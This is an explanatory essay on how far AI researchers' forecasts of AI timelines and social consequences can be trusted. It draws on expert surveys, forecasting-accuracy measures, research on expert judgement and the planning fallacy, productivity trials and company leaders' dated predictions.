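# Whether AI researchers' opinions are reliable evidence about AI timelines and social consequences

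## What AI researchers forecast, and what makes a forecast evidence

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, given as a date or as a probability by a date. Many of the most quoted timelines come from AI researchers, the people who do technical research on AI. Journalists report these forecasts and governments plan around them. Since 2016, survey organisers have collected thousands of them, usually together with the researchers' views on what advanced AI will do to jobs, politics and human survival. People disagree about how much weight these opinions deserve. Researchers know the technology well, but building it is a different task from predicting when it will arrive and what will follow. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who run the largest survey, acknowledge in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that their respondents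 are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

### Forecasts in late 2026

By the end of November 2026, people who follow AI for a living had published forecasts that lay decades apart. The latest dates came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, proven forecasters and the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on the panel, answering in April and May 2026, put the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050. AGI here means a system on commercial sale that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. (A footnote in the same publication sets a higher bar, top human performance, which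 leaves some doubt about the exact target.)

The 2050 date is also conditional. The institute first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. It then asked for the year, assuming this happens, and the median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the medians gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough, since the median answers may come from different people, but the unconditional date is certainly later than 2050.

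The AI Futures Project, a group that builds models of AI progress, gave a much earlier forecast. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

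Others who follow the field closely expect full automation to take longer. The researcher Ege Erdil, for instance, has argued for later dates and doubts that there will be a rapid intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI.

The forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher running on its own servers years before anyone sells a system that does the work of lawyers and accountants at an acceptable price, and more time could pass before half of a panel agrees that such a system counts. Full automation, in its ordinary sense, also includes plumbing and surgery. But different definitions don't explain the whole gap. AI that can automate all white-collar work is close to what LEAP calls AGI. Lifland and colleagues gave it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, while the median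 LEAP expert gave it a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming it arrives before 2100.

Timing explains some of the remaining difference. As late as August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Then METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. So the LEAP experts answered without evidence that the AI Futures Project considered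 decisive, and the project reached its new date partly because its old model had failed.

New evidence does not bring everyone into agreement. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected other people's revisions after the METR report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, came to expect superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics, but they figured less in headlines. The headline on Croxton's (2026) *‘I was seriously wrong’*, for instance, was that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

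Lab insiders, the employees and leaders of the companies that build the most capable models, mostly give earlier dates than other forecasters. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising LEAP's first results, contrasted the panel's later dates with industry leaders' predictions of human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Their staff seem to share this outlook. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

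### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Individual forecasts like these reach the public because somebody chose to publish them. Surveys are meant to show what researchers think when they haven't been selected for their striking views. The longest-running is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

ESPAI surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2022 these were two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal. Most of those invited do not answer. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers and 738 (17%) replied, some only in part. For 2023, a reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) put the response rate at 15% and worried about non-response bias, the distortion that arises when those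 who answer hold different opinions from those who don't.

The survey's main target is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group of respondents forecasts full automation of labour, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concern feasibility, not adoption. In 2023, respondents also forecast when 39 nearer-term tasks, such as folding laundry and building a payment website from scratch, would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could make AI do the task within a year if it chose to.

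Respondents give three points on a curve. Half of them receive fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supply the number of years, and the other half receive fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 ahead, and supply the probabilities. Fixed years produce considerably later dates. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average all the curves, and find the year at which the average reaches 50%. This combined forecast can differ from the median answer. For full automation of labour, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) lists a median answer in 2016 of a 50% chance within 100 years, or by 2116, while the combined forecast for that round reached 50% in 2136.

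| ESPAI round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts keeps its survey short by giving people different questions, so each date is based on fewer answers than there were respondents. In 2023, the HLMI date was based on 1,714 answers and the date for full automation of labour on 774.

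Nearly all the questions stayed the same from round to round, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so changes in the forecasts between rounds are meaningful. The forecast date for HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022, which meant that the expected wait fell from 45 years to 37, as AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) pointed out. ChatGPT was then released, and in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds the date moved thirteen years earlier. The same averaged forecast in 2023 gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

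The column for full automation of labour is harder to take at face value. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, but researchers put the two about 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why, though they suspect the wording of the questions. Respondents also disagreed with one another about when HLMI will arrive. The 2023 forecast has a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 one only because more people answered, which makes the estimate of the average view more precise but leaves individual views as scattered as before.

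Another 1,580 researchers answered the survey in December 2024. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This is the most recent large survey of AI researchers, but it may be out of date, since one METR report can move a forecasting group's dates by more than a year.

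### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP avoids the delay by surveying its panel monthly. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in 2025, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its aim as mapping the full spectrum of views among computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The expert group also includes policy researchers and people from industry, so its median doesn't represent AI researchers alone. LEAP's 2050 and ESPAI's 2047 therefore differ in the professions surveyed as well as in the definitions used.

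The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, usually about world events such as elections and wars. Their record shows that they handle probabilities well, but their accuracy may not carry over to AI. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they underestimated the previous eighteen months of AI progress by more than AI experts did. Their AGI forecasts now differ little from the experts', with a median of 2047 under the same condition.

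Unlike ESPAI, LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly. When an ESPAI date changes between surveys, some of the change could come from having different respondents. In LEAP, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first wave, in summer 2025, and the eighth, in spring 2026. Both times they rated the impact AI will have had by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, like the credit card, and level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though about three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

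Many LEAP questions will also be resolved soon, so anyone will be able to score the panel's forecasts. In wave 8, the institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

Other questions have no such answer, so the institute asks panellists to predict what the panel will say. For the AGI question, the event they forecast is a majority of LEAP panellists agreeing that AGI has arrived. The results are easy to misread. Wladawsky-Berger reported from the first wave that the average expert saw only a 23% chance of "rapid" progress, the fastest of LEAP's scenarios for 2030. But panellists had been asked to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled that scenario. Someone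 who is sure that share will be 23% may think the chance of rapid progress is close to nil, because they expect the other 77% to choose a slower scenario. A comment under *Introducing LEAP* records that the Forecasting Research Institute reworded its report after a critic pointed this out.

### Capability, social effects and catastrophe

Surveys and interviews tend to ask researchers several different questions in one sitting, and listeners then hear the answers as a single opinion about "the future of AI". When a capability will arrive depends on research factors such as algorithms, computing power and money. How it will affect society depends on what firms buy, what laws allow and what customers tolerate. Whether it will end in catastrophe depends on all of these factors and on how AI systems with abilities that nobody has yet observed would behave.

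Sarma and colleagues similarly separate technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society, and they attribute much apparent disagreement to people forecasting different stages. The stages are easy to mix up, and their own review does so. The review, which language models drafted under human direction and humans fact-checked, describes ESPAI's question on full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, although respondents were told to ignore adoption.

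Anthropic's staff and US workers disagree mostly about what AI will be able to do. More than half of Anthropic's staff think that by 2030 AI could handle at least four fifths of what they now do at work, while only 5% of US workers think so of their own jobs. Sacher and colleagues found little sign that the two groups also have different theories of how automation affects employment. In both groups, people who expect AI to take over more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link between the two beliefs is about equally strong. Researchers have some special knowledge of what AI will be able to do, but the staff of an AI company seem to reason about the step from capability to unemployment much as everyone else does.

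In LEAP's eighth wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years, compared with 42.0% of the public. But 68.4% of the experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and on this the public agreed with them.

ESPAI respondents are asked to suppose that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023 the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. Every respondent also gets another question on much the same subject, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* stresses that the four wordings drew similar answers. One of the four sets a limit of 100 years, but none is about when HLMI will arrive. A researcher may think HLMI is a century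 off and very dangerous, or that it is imminent and harmless. Yet in public debate, people often make predictions about timing and danger together. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a potential takeover by AIs within six to twelve months. A listener could have good grounds to believe the prediction about progress and still have to judge the one about takeover separately.

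The forecasts differ just as much in how they can be checked. Forecasts of capabilities can be checked within months by whether a model passes a test. Forecasts about jobs take longer to check, and economists then argue about whether AI caused the change in employment. There may never be a way to score an estimate of the chance of extinction.

### What "reliable" can mean

Researchers' forecasts can be reliable in several senses. The most demanding is calibration, which means that about 70% of the events a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. People can use a calibrated forecaster's probabilities without adjusting them.

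However, calibration alone is easy to achieve. A forecaster who knows that it rains on one day in five can say "20%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated without looking at the sky. So a useful forecaster also needs discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't.

The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, rewards both. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

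Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. One who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose two people estimate the probability that each of ten AI milestones will be reached within a year, and two of the ten are. A cautious forecaster gives each milestone 20%. An enthusiast gives 90% to the two that are reached and 60% to the eight that aren't.

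- The cautious forecaster scores (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.16.
- The enthusiast scores (2 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.29.

By this measure the enthusiast does worse than someone who says 50% every time. The enthusiast's probabilities imply that between six and seven milestones will be reached, more than three times the true number. But the enthusiast separated the two groups perfectly, while the cautious forecaster did not separate them at all.

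A standard way of splitting the Brier score makes this visible:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happen. Resolution measures how far those frequencies depart from the overall rate, and so how well the forecaster sorts events. Uncertainty depends only on the overall rate, so it is the same for every forecaster, and here it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The cautious forecaster's score is 0 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.16. The enthusiast has a very large calibration error but the best resolution the ten events allow, for a score of 0.29 − 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.29.

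Someone who has followed the enthusiast's forecasts for a few years can correct them by reading "90%" as yes and "60%" as no, and will then be more accurate than either forecaster. The cautious forecaster's numbers can't be corrected this way because they don't separate what will happen from what won't. Todd scored AI company leaders' forecasts and found that they were slightly too early, an error that can also be corrected.

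Correcting a forecast for its likely error requires a track record, though, and this is where long-range timelines are weakest. Sarma and colleagues list a lack of resolved forecasts from which to judge calibration among the gaps in AGI forecasting. There are no past arrivals of HLMI against which to check researchers' dates. Anyone who wants to correct a researcher's forecast of 2047 has to estimate the error from shorter, easier forecasts and assume that it keeps the same size and direction over twenty years.

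A forecast can be reliable in a weaker sense without such a record. It is informative if the forecaster is more likely to make it when the predicted event is coming than when it isn't, and the ratio of those two likelihoods determines how much a listener should update. Someone who has announced every January for thirty years that human-level AI is two years away gives listeners no information, even in the year the prediction is right, because the announcement never depended on the state of AI. The AI Futures Project at least shifted its forecast in November 2026 in response to an estimate METR had published. How informative that shift was depends on how good METR's estimate was, and on whether the group would have left its forecast unchanged if the estimate had been low.

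## What researchers know about the future of their own projects

A forecast can track the state of AI only if the forecaster has had some way to learn how current results bear on future ones. Psychologists have studied for decades when professionals learn this kind of thing from experience, and have found that it depends more on what the professionals are trying to judge than on how clever or well informed they are.

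### When experts judge well

Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman started with opposing views of expert intuition. Klein studied fire commanders and kept meeting ones who could sense that a building was about to collapse. Kahneman, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, assessed candidates for officer training. He felt sure that he could tell how each one would turn out, even after the training school's statistics showed that his assessments were nearly worthless. They later spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed.

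Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that some cues reliably predict what happens next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, because the infants showed signs that the nurses had learned to recognize from seeing many sick infants. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already be reflected in the price.

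A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many well-judged bets, but good judgement wins money over time, so they can learn from the results. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who predicted which hospital patients would develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without handwashing between patients, and so made the predictions come true by spreading the disease.

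The psychologist James Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of task. Those who thought poorly of experts had mostly studied people like clinical psychologists, while those who admired experts had studied people like physicists. His review found real expertise among livestock judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants and insurance analysts. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did badly despite their experience. The successful groups tended to judge things that stay the same and to get good feedback on problems that recur. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision-making is real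 but appears only under identifiable conditions.

Nurses, physicians and auditors are on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may be very good with accounts receivable and much worse at noticing fraud. Kahneman and Klein think that people in most professions have skill in some tasks and none in others that look similar, and can't tell which are which. They often get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, which makes them confident. They stay confident because feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

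The largest test of long-term judgement is Philip Tetlock's almost 20-year study of political and economic experts, which he published as a book in 2005. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). Most questions had three possible outcomes, and the experts rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of a country's economic growth, which could be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Someone who knew nothing could rate the three outcomes equally, which gave Tetlock a baseline for judging the experts.

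In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Experts who drew on many sources and analytical tools and spoke in probabilities, whom Tetlock called foxes, did better than chance. The hedgehogs, who applied one big idea everywhere and were more likely to call things certain or impossible, did worse than chance.

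Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, objects that the experts did badly but others did worse, so the study doesn't prove that experts know nothing, as people often claim. Kahneman and Klein are harsher, saying that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that nobody can make long-range political forecasts because history depends on too many accidents. On either reading, expertise added little, and a crude extrapolation was hard to beat.

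### Next year's benchmarks and human-level AI

AI research has some of the regularity that political forecasting lacks. The best-known examples are scaling laws, which relate a model's error in predicting text to the computing power and data used to train it. Sarma and colleagues note that these laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and they cite METR's finding that the length of software and research tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Researchers also get fast feedback, since those who guess how the next model will score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, often find out within months and can then guess again.

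So forecasting next year's scores is a little like forecasting the weather. In their essay, Gardner and Tetlock rank weather forecasters among the best-calibrated professionals, because forecasters make explicit predictions and soon learn whether they were right. According to the essay, their skill extends only about a week ahead. Beyond that, what forecasters know no longer helps them predict the weather, however good they are at their jobs.

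Even over short ranges, the feedback in AI has flaws. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, was meant to stay hard for years. GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. The leading models then clustered in the high 80s, so their scores hardly distinguished them. Some of the scores may also have come from models trained on the test questions. When researchers hid one of the answer options, GPT-4 could guess the missing text 57% of the time. Someone who learns from results like these may become good at predicting scores without learning much about ability. Fast feedback and a steady trend don't guarantee accurate forecasts either. Todd found that most of LEAP's experts still guessed too low on recent benchmarks.

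Predictions of human-level AI fail the feedback condition because there are no past arrivals to learn from. Regularity is also in doubt, because researchers disagree about which trend to watch. Some think that more computing power and data, with small improvements, will be enough. Others think that current systems lack something essential, in which case the trends could continue without ever producing human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the field may have no shared standard for what counts as evidence on this. The date also depends on investment, regulation and politics, where Tetlock's experts predicted badly. By these criteria, researchers somewhat resemble weather forecasters when they predict next year's scores, but are closer to intelligence analysts when they predict human-level AI.

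The comparison is imperfect because Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, the judgement that comes to mind unbidden, and a researcher who extends a trend line isn't relying on intuition. Extending trends is close to the simple rule that beat Tetlock's experts. Good theory can also stand in for feedback. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that experts predicted the existence of the Higgs boson. Physicists could do this without practising on earlier cases because they could work out what to expect from theory. AI researchers can predict how a model's error will fall as they scale it up, but they have no comparable theory of which jobs a model with a given error can do. AI Impacts concluded that predictions of AI timelines were probably less reliable than many other kinds of prediction, though still potentially "fairly informative".

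Superforecasters have a better record than AI researchers, who mostly lack practice in forecasting, but they mostly lack technical knowledge of AI. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much each kind of expertise should count. Researchers can speak with some confidence about narrower matters than dates, because they know which methods have already failed, which results are probably flukes, and which obstacles their colleagues are close to removing.

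### The planning fallacy

Researchers also have plans, and people who forecast from a plan tend to believe that their own project will go as planned, even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. The planners of the Sydney Opera House, for example, expected in 1957 to finish early in 1963 for $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million.

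Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. On average, those who finished had predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. The students also predicted a date assuming everything went "as poorly as it possibly could". That prediction averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met it. The researchers studied students because they had little to gain by deceiving anyone. Backers of big construction projects may give low estimates on purpose to win approval, so those projects are poor evidence about psychology.

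Later experiments used smaller tasks, from essays to fixing a bicycle.

| Task | Days predicted | Days taken | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| School task chosen by the student | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Other task chosen by the student | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| Computer exercise, no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |
| Computer exercise, after recalling past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% |
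| Computer exercise, after linking past work to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% |

The students who chose their own tasks were, on average, 74% sure of finishing the school task on time and 70% sure of finishing the non-school one. Telling some of them that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, so they were probably not just trying to look good. Buehler and colleagues had another group say their thoughts aloud while predicting. About 71% of the thoughts were plans for getting the work done, 3% were about possible problems, and 7% were about past experience, good or bad.

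The remedy is to start from how long similar projects took in the past. When the computer exercise tested this, asking students to recall their past assignments hardly helped. They remembered that they usually finish about a day before the deadline, but still predicted that they would finish much earlier. The excess optimism disappeared only when they also had to work out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and describe how that might happen.

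But this made the forecasts less biased without making them more accurate. Predictions missed by an average of 1.8 days without any prompt and 1.9 days with the full remedy. About 70% of the students predicted too early a date without the prompt, whereas with the full remedy the errors went in both directions and roughly cancelled out. The remedy therefore greatly helps someone who plans around the average of many such forecasts, but not someone who relies on a single one.

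The thesis predictions were also informative despite their bias. Students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A supervisor who knew the usual delay could have multiplied every predicted time by about 1.6 to get a decent schedule. A listener can correct for a consistently overoptimistic enthusiast in much the same way.

An AI company can apply the remedy to its next model by looking up how late its previous models were. The remedy is much harder to apply to human-level AI, which could be compared to other software projects, to nuclear fusion or to flight. Each comparison gives a different delay, and most of the disagreement is about which one to use.

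The planning fallacy also doesn't imply that AI researchers in general will expect human-level AI too soon, because it concerns people's predictions about their own tasks. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when someone else would finish, the observers guessed too late. A researcher who answers a survey about the whole field has no plan for reaching human-level AI and is mostly an observer of other people's work. A team with a roadmap and a budget is more like the students, since it is predicting its own progress. This suggests that people running AI companies will predict human-level AI too early, and that researchers elsewhere will be less prone to this error or may even predict it too late.

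### Wright and Fermi

Researchers sometimes badly underestimate how close their own work is to succeeding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, gives two examples in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky uses these cases to argue that important technologies very often seem decades away when they are less than five years away, even to the scientists about to build them.

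Both remarks are recollections. Wright told his story in a speech in France in 1908, when he was already famous and it made a good story. He added that he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. The Fermi figure comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who remembered Fermi calling a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, putting it at 10%. Yudkowsky gives the same estimate as 90% against, which makes it sound more like a blunder. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes see a 10% event happen, so a single surprise of this size is weak evidence about Fermi's judgement, though Wright's error is harder to excuse.

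Any one of these cases is enough to show that people deeply involved in a project can be far too pessimistic about it, even shortly before it succeeds. But the cases can't show how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose them knowing that the technology arrived soon afterwards, and nobody collects the remarks of engineers who said "fifty years" and were right. Someone with the opposite view could list many inventors who promised success within two years and never delivered. To learn whether "decades away" is a sign of imminent success, one would need a list of technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out, along with what their builders said at the time.

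Wright's mistake is more consistent with the students' results than it seems. The students knew every remaining step but forgot about interruptions. In 1901, Wright had just spent a season flying a glider that produced far less lift than the published tables predicted, and he had no working plan to be optimistic about. If that explains the difference, a researcher's confidence that human-level AI is far off may partly come from not seeing how to build it, which is weaker evidence than knowing that no way exists.

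### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Researchers can also misjudge what AI is doing for them now. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the Cursor code editor with Anthropic's Claude models.

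The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could tell a long task from a short one. Their error was specifically in judging how AI changed those times. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest why. A developer does each task only once, with AI or without it, and finds out how long it took that way but never how long it would have taken the other way. Someone can therefore use AI every day for months without getting clear feedback on whether it saves time.

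Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result, told them how the study worked and offered them money for accuracy. The 34 economists predicted a time saving of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, predicted 38%. Both groups' predictions were less accurate than the developers' own. Knowing how the models work gave the machine-learning experts no visible advantage over the economists in predicting the effect of using one on a million lines of old code.

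The trial was small, and its setting made it hard for AI to help. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects had high standards that the AI often failed to meet. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed up less experienced people or smaller projects, and that better models might soon speed up these same developers.

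METR tried to find out with a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR regards both estimates as unreliable because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger because the experiment was missing the people and tasks that AI helped most.

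The developers' belief was false when they stated it but may have become true within the year, so the trial is weak evidence against forecasts of AI progress. It is better evidence against relying on self-reports. Timeline forecasts often depend on how much AI is already speeding up AI research, and Sarma and colleagues note that the evidence on this comes largely from researchers at the leading companies describing their own work. Those researchers may be right, but they could also be sincerely mistaken, as the developers were.

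### What lab insiders add, and what distorts their forecasts

Lab insiders have evidence that nobody else has. They see results from models that the public will not use for months, and they know about failed approaches that were never made public. Their companies also hold data that could replace self-reports, such as records of whether a person or an AI wrote each piece of code.

Researchers also control part of what they are predicting. When the head of an AI company forecasts much larger training runs next year, the forecast partly describes the company's own order for chips. Forecasts can also help make themselves true. Gordon Moore's observation about the growth in the number of components on a chip became a schedule for the industry because no manufacturer wanted to fall behind it, and Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Optimistic AI forecasts similarly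 attract money and talent, which speed up the work. A self-fulfilling forecast is as useful as any other to someone who only wants to know when AI will arrive, but researchers' control over the outcome is limited, because a company can buy chips and hire people but can't guarantee a breakthrough.

The same position gives insiders reasons to name early dates. A company that needs tens of billions of dollars has to persuade investors that the return is near, and talented engineers would rather join a project due in 2028 than one due in 2060. People who think a company's plans are fantasy tend to leave or never apply, while those who stay have friends there, own shares and have spent years on the plans. All of this can favor early forecasts without anyone lying. AI Impacts estimated in 2015 that because optimists are more likely to go into AI, the median forecast of people in the field could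 be around two decades too early. That figure can't apply to today's insiders, since most of their dates are less than two decades away, but the same selection effect can still make their forecasts too early.

Shared beliefs also make agreement among insiders weaker evidence. Sarma and colleagues point out that labs and forecasting groups share social networks and incentives, and so may make the same errors. Ten colleagues may all say 2028 for the same reason. The incentives don't all favour early dates, since a forecast of imminent, powerful AI can attract regulators as well as investors.

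Outsiders usually learn about insiders' private results from the companies themselves, which choose which scores to report. Those scores are still evidence, but outsiders can't easily tell how much incentives shaped them. When OpenAI announced how well its o3 model did on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, the public learned the same day that OpenAI had funded the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking, and that version differed substantially from the one it released.

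### Dated forecasts by company leaders

Forecasts with dates are the best check on whether insiders' knowledge outweighs these distortions. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. He called it a goal and said that OpenAI might totally fail. In September 2026, OpenAI said that it had succeeded, though it had chosen the target and the date and judged the result itself. By its own figures, in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Interns vary in ability, so it is unclear whether this meets the goal. Still, OpenAI came close enough to its vague goal to claim success after eleven months, which suggests that its leaders had a fair idea of what they could build in that time.

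In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the bolder forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this as missed. When he made it, experienced developers in the METR trial were rejecting most of what Anthropic's models suggested. In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's coding tool produced about 4% of code changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Other companies' tools and unlabelled AI code would raise the total, but the figure is far below the 90% Amodei forecast.

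Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so he was much closer to right about companies like his own than about the software industry as a whole. We would expect this from someone who is skilled at one task but not at a related one. He could see what his models and engineers were doing, but he had no special insight into how quickly banks and hospitals would change the way they work.

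AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and counted only one as a hit. The other four were for too much too soon. One, attributed to Altman, was that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, but he wrote only that they might. The site collects "the loudest public predictions about AI", which are mostly extreme, and extreme predictions usually fail. Its 20% success rate therefore has the same flaw as the stories about Wright and Fermi.

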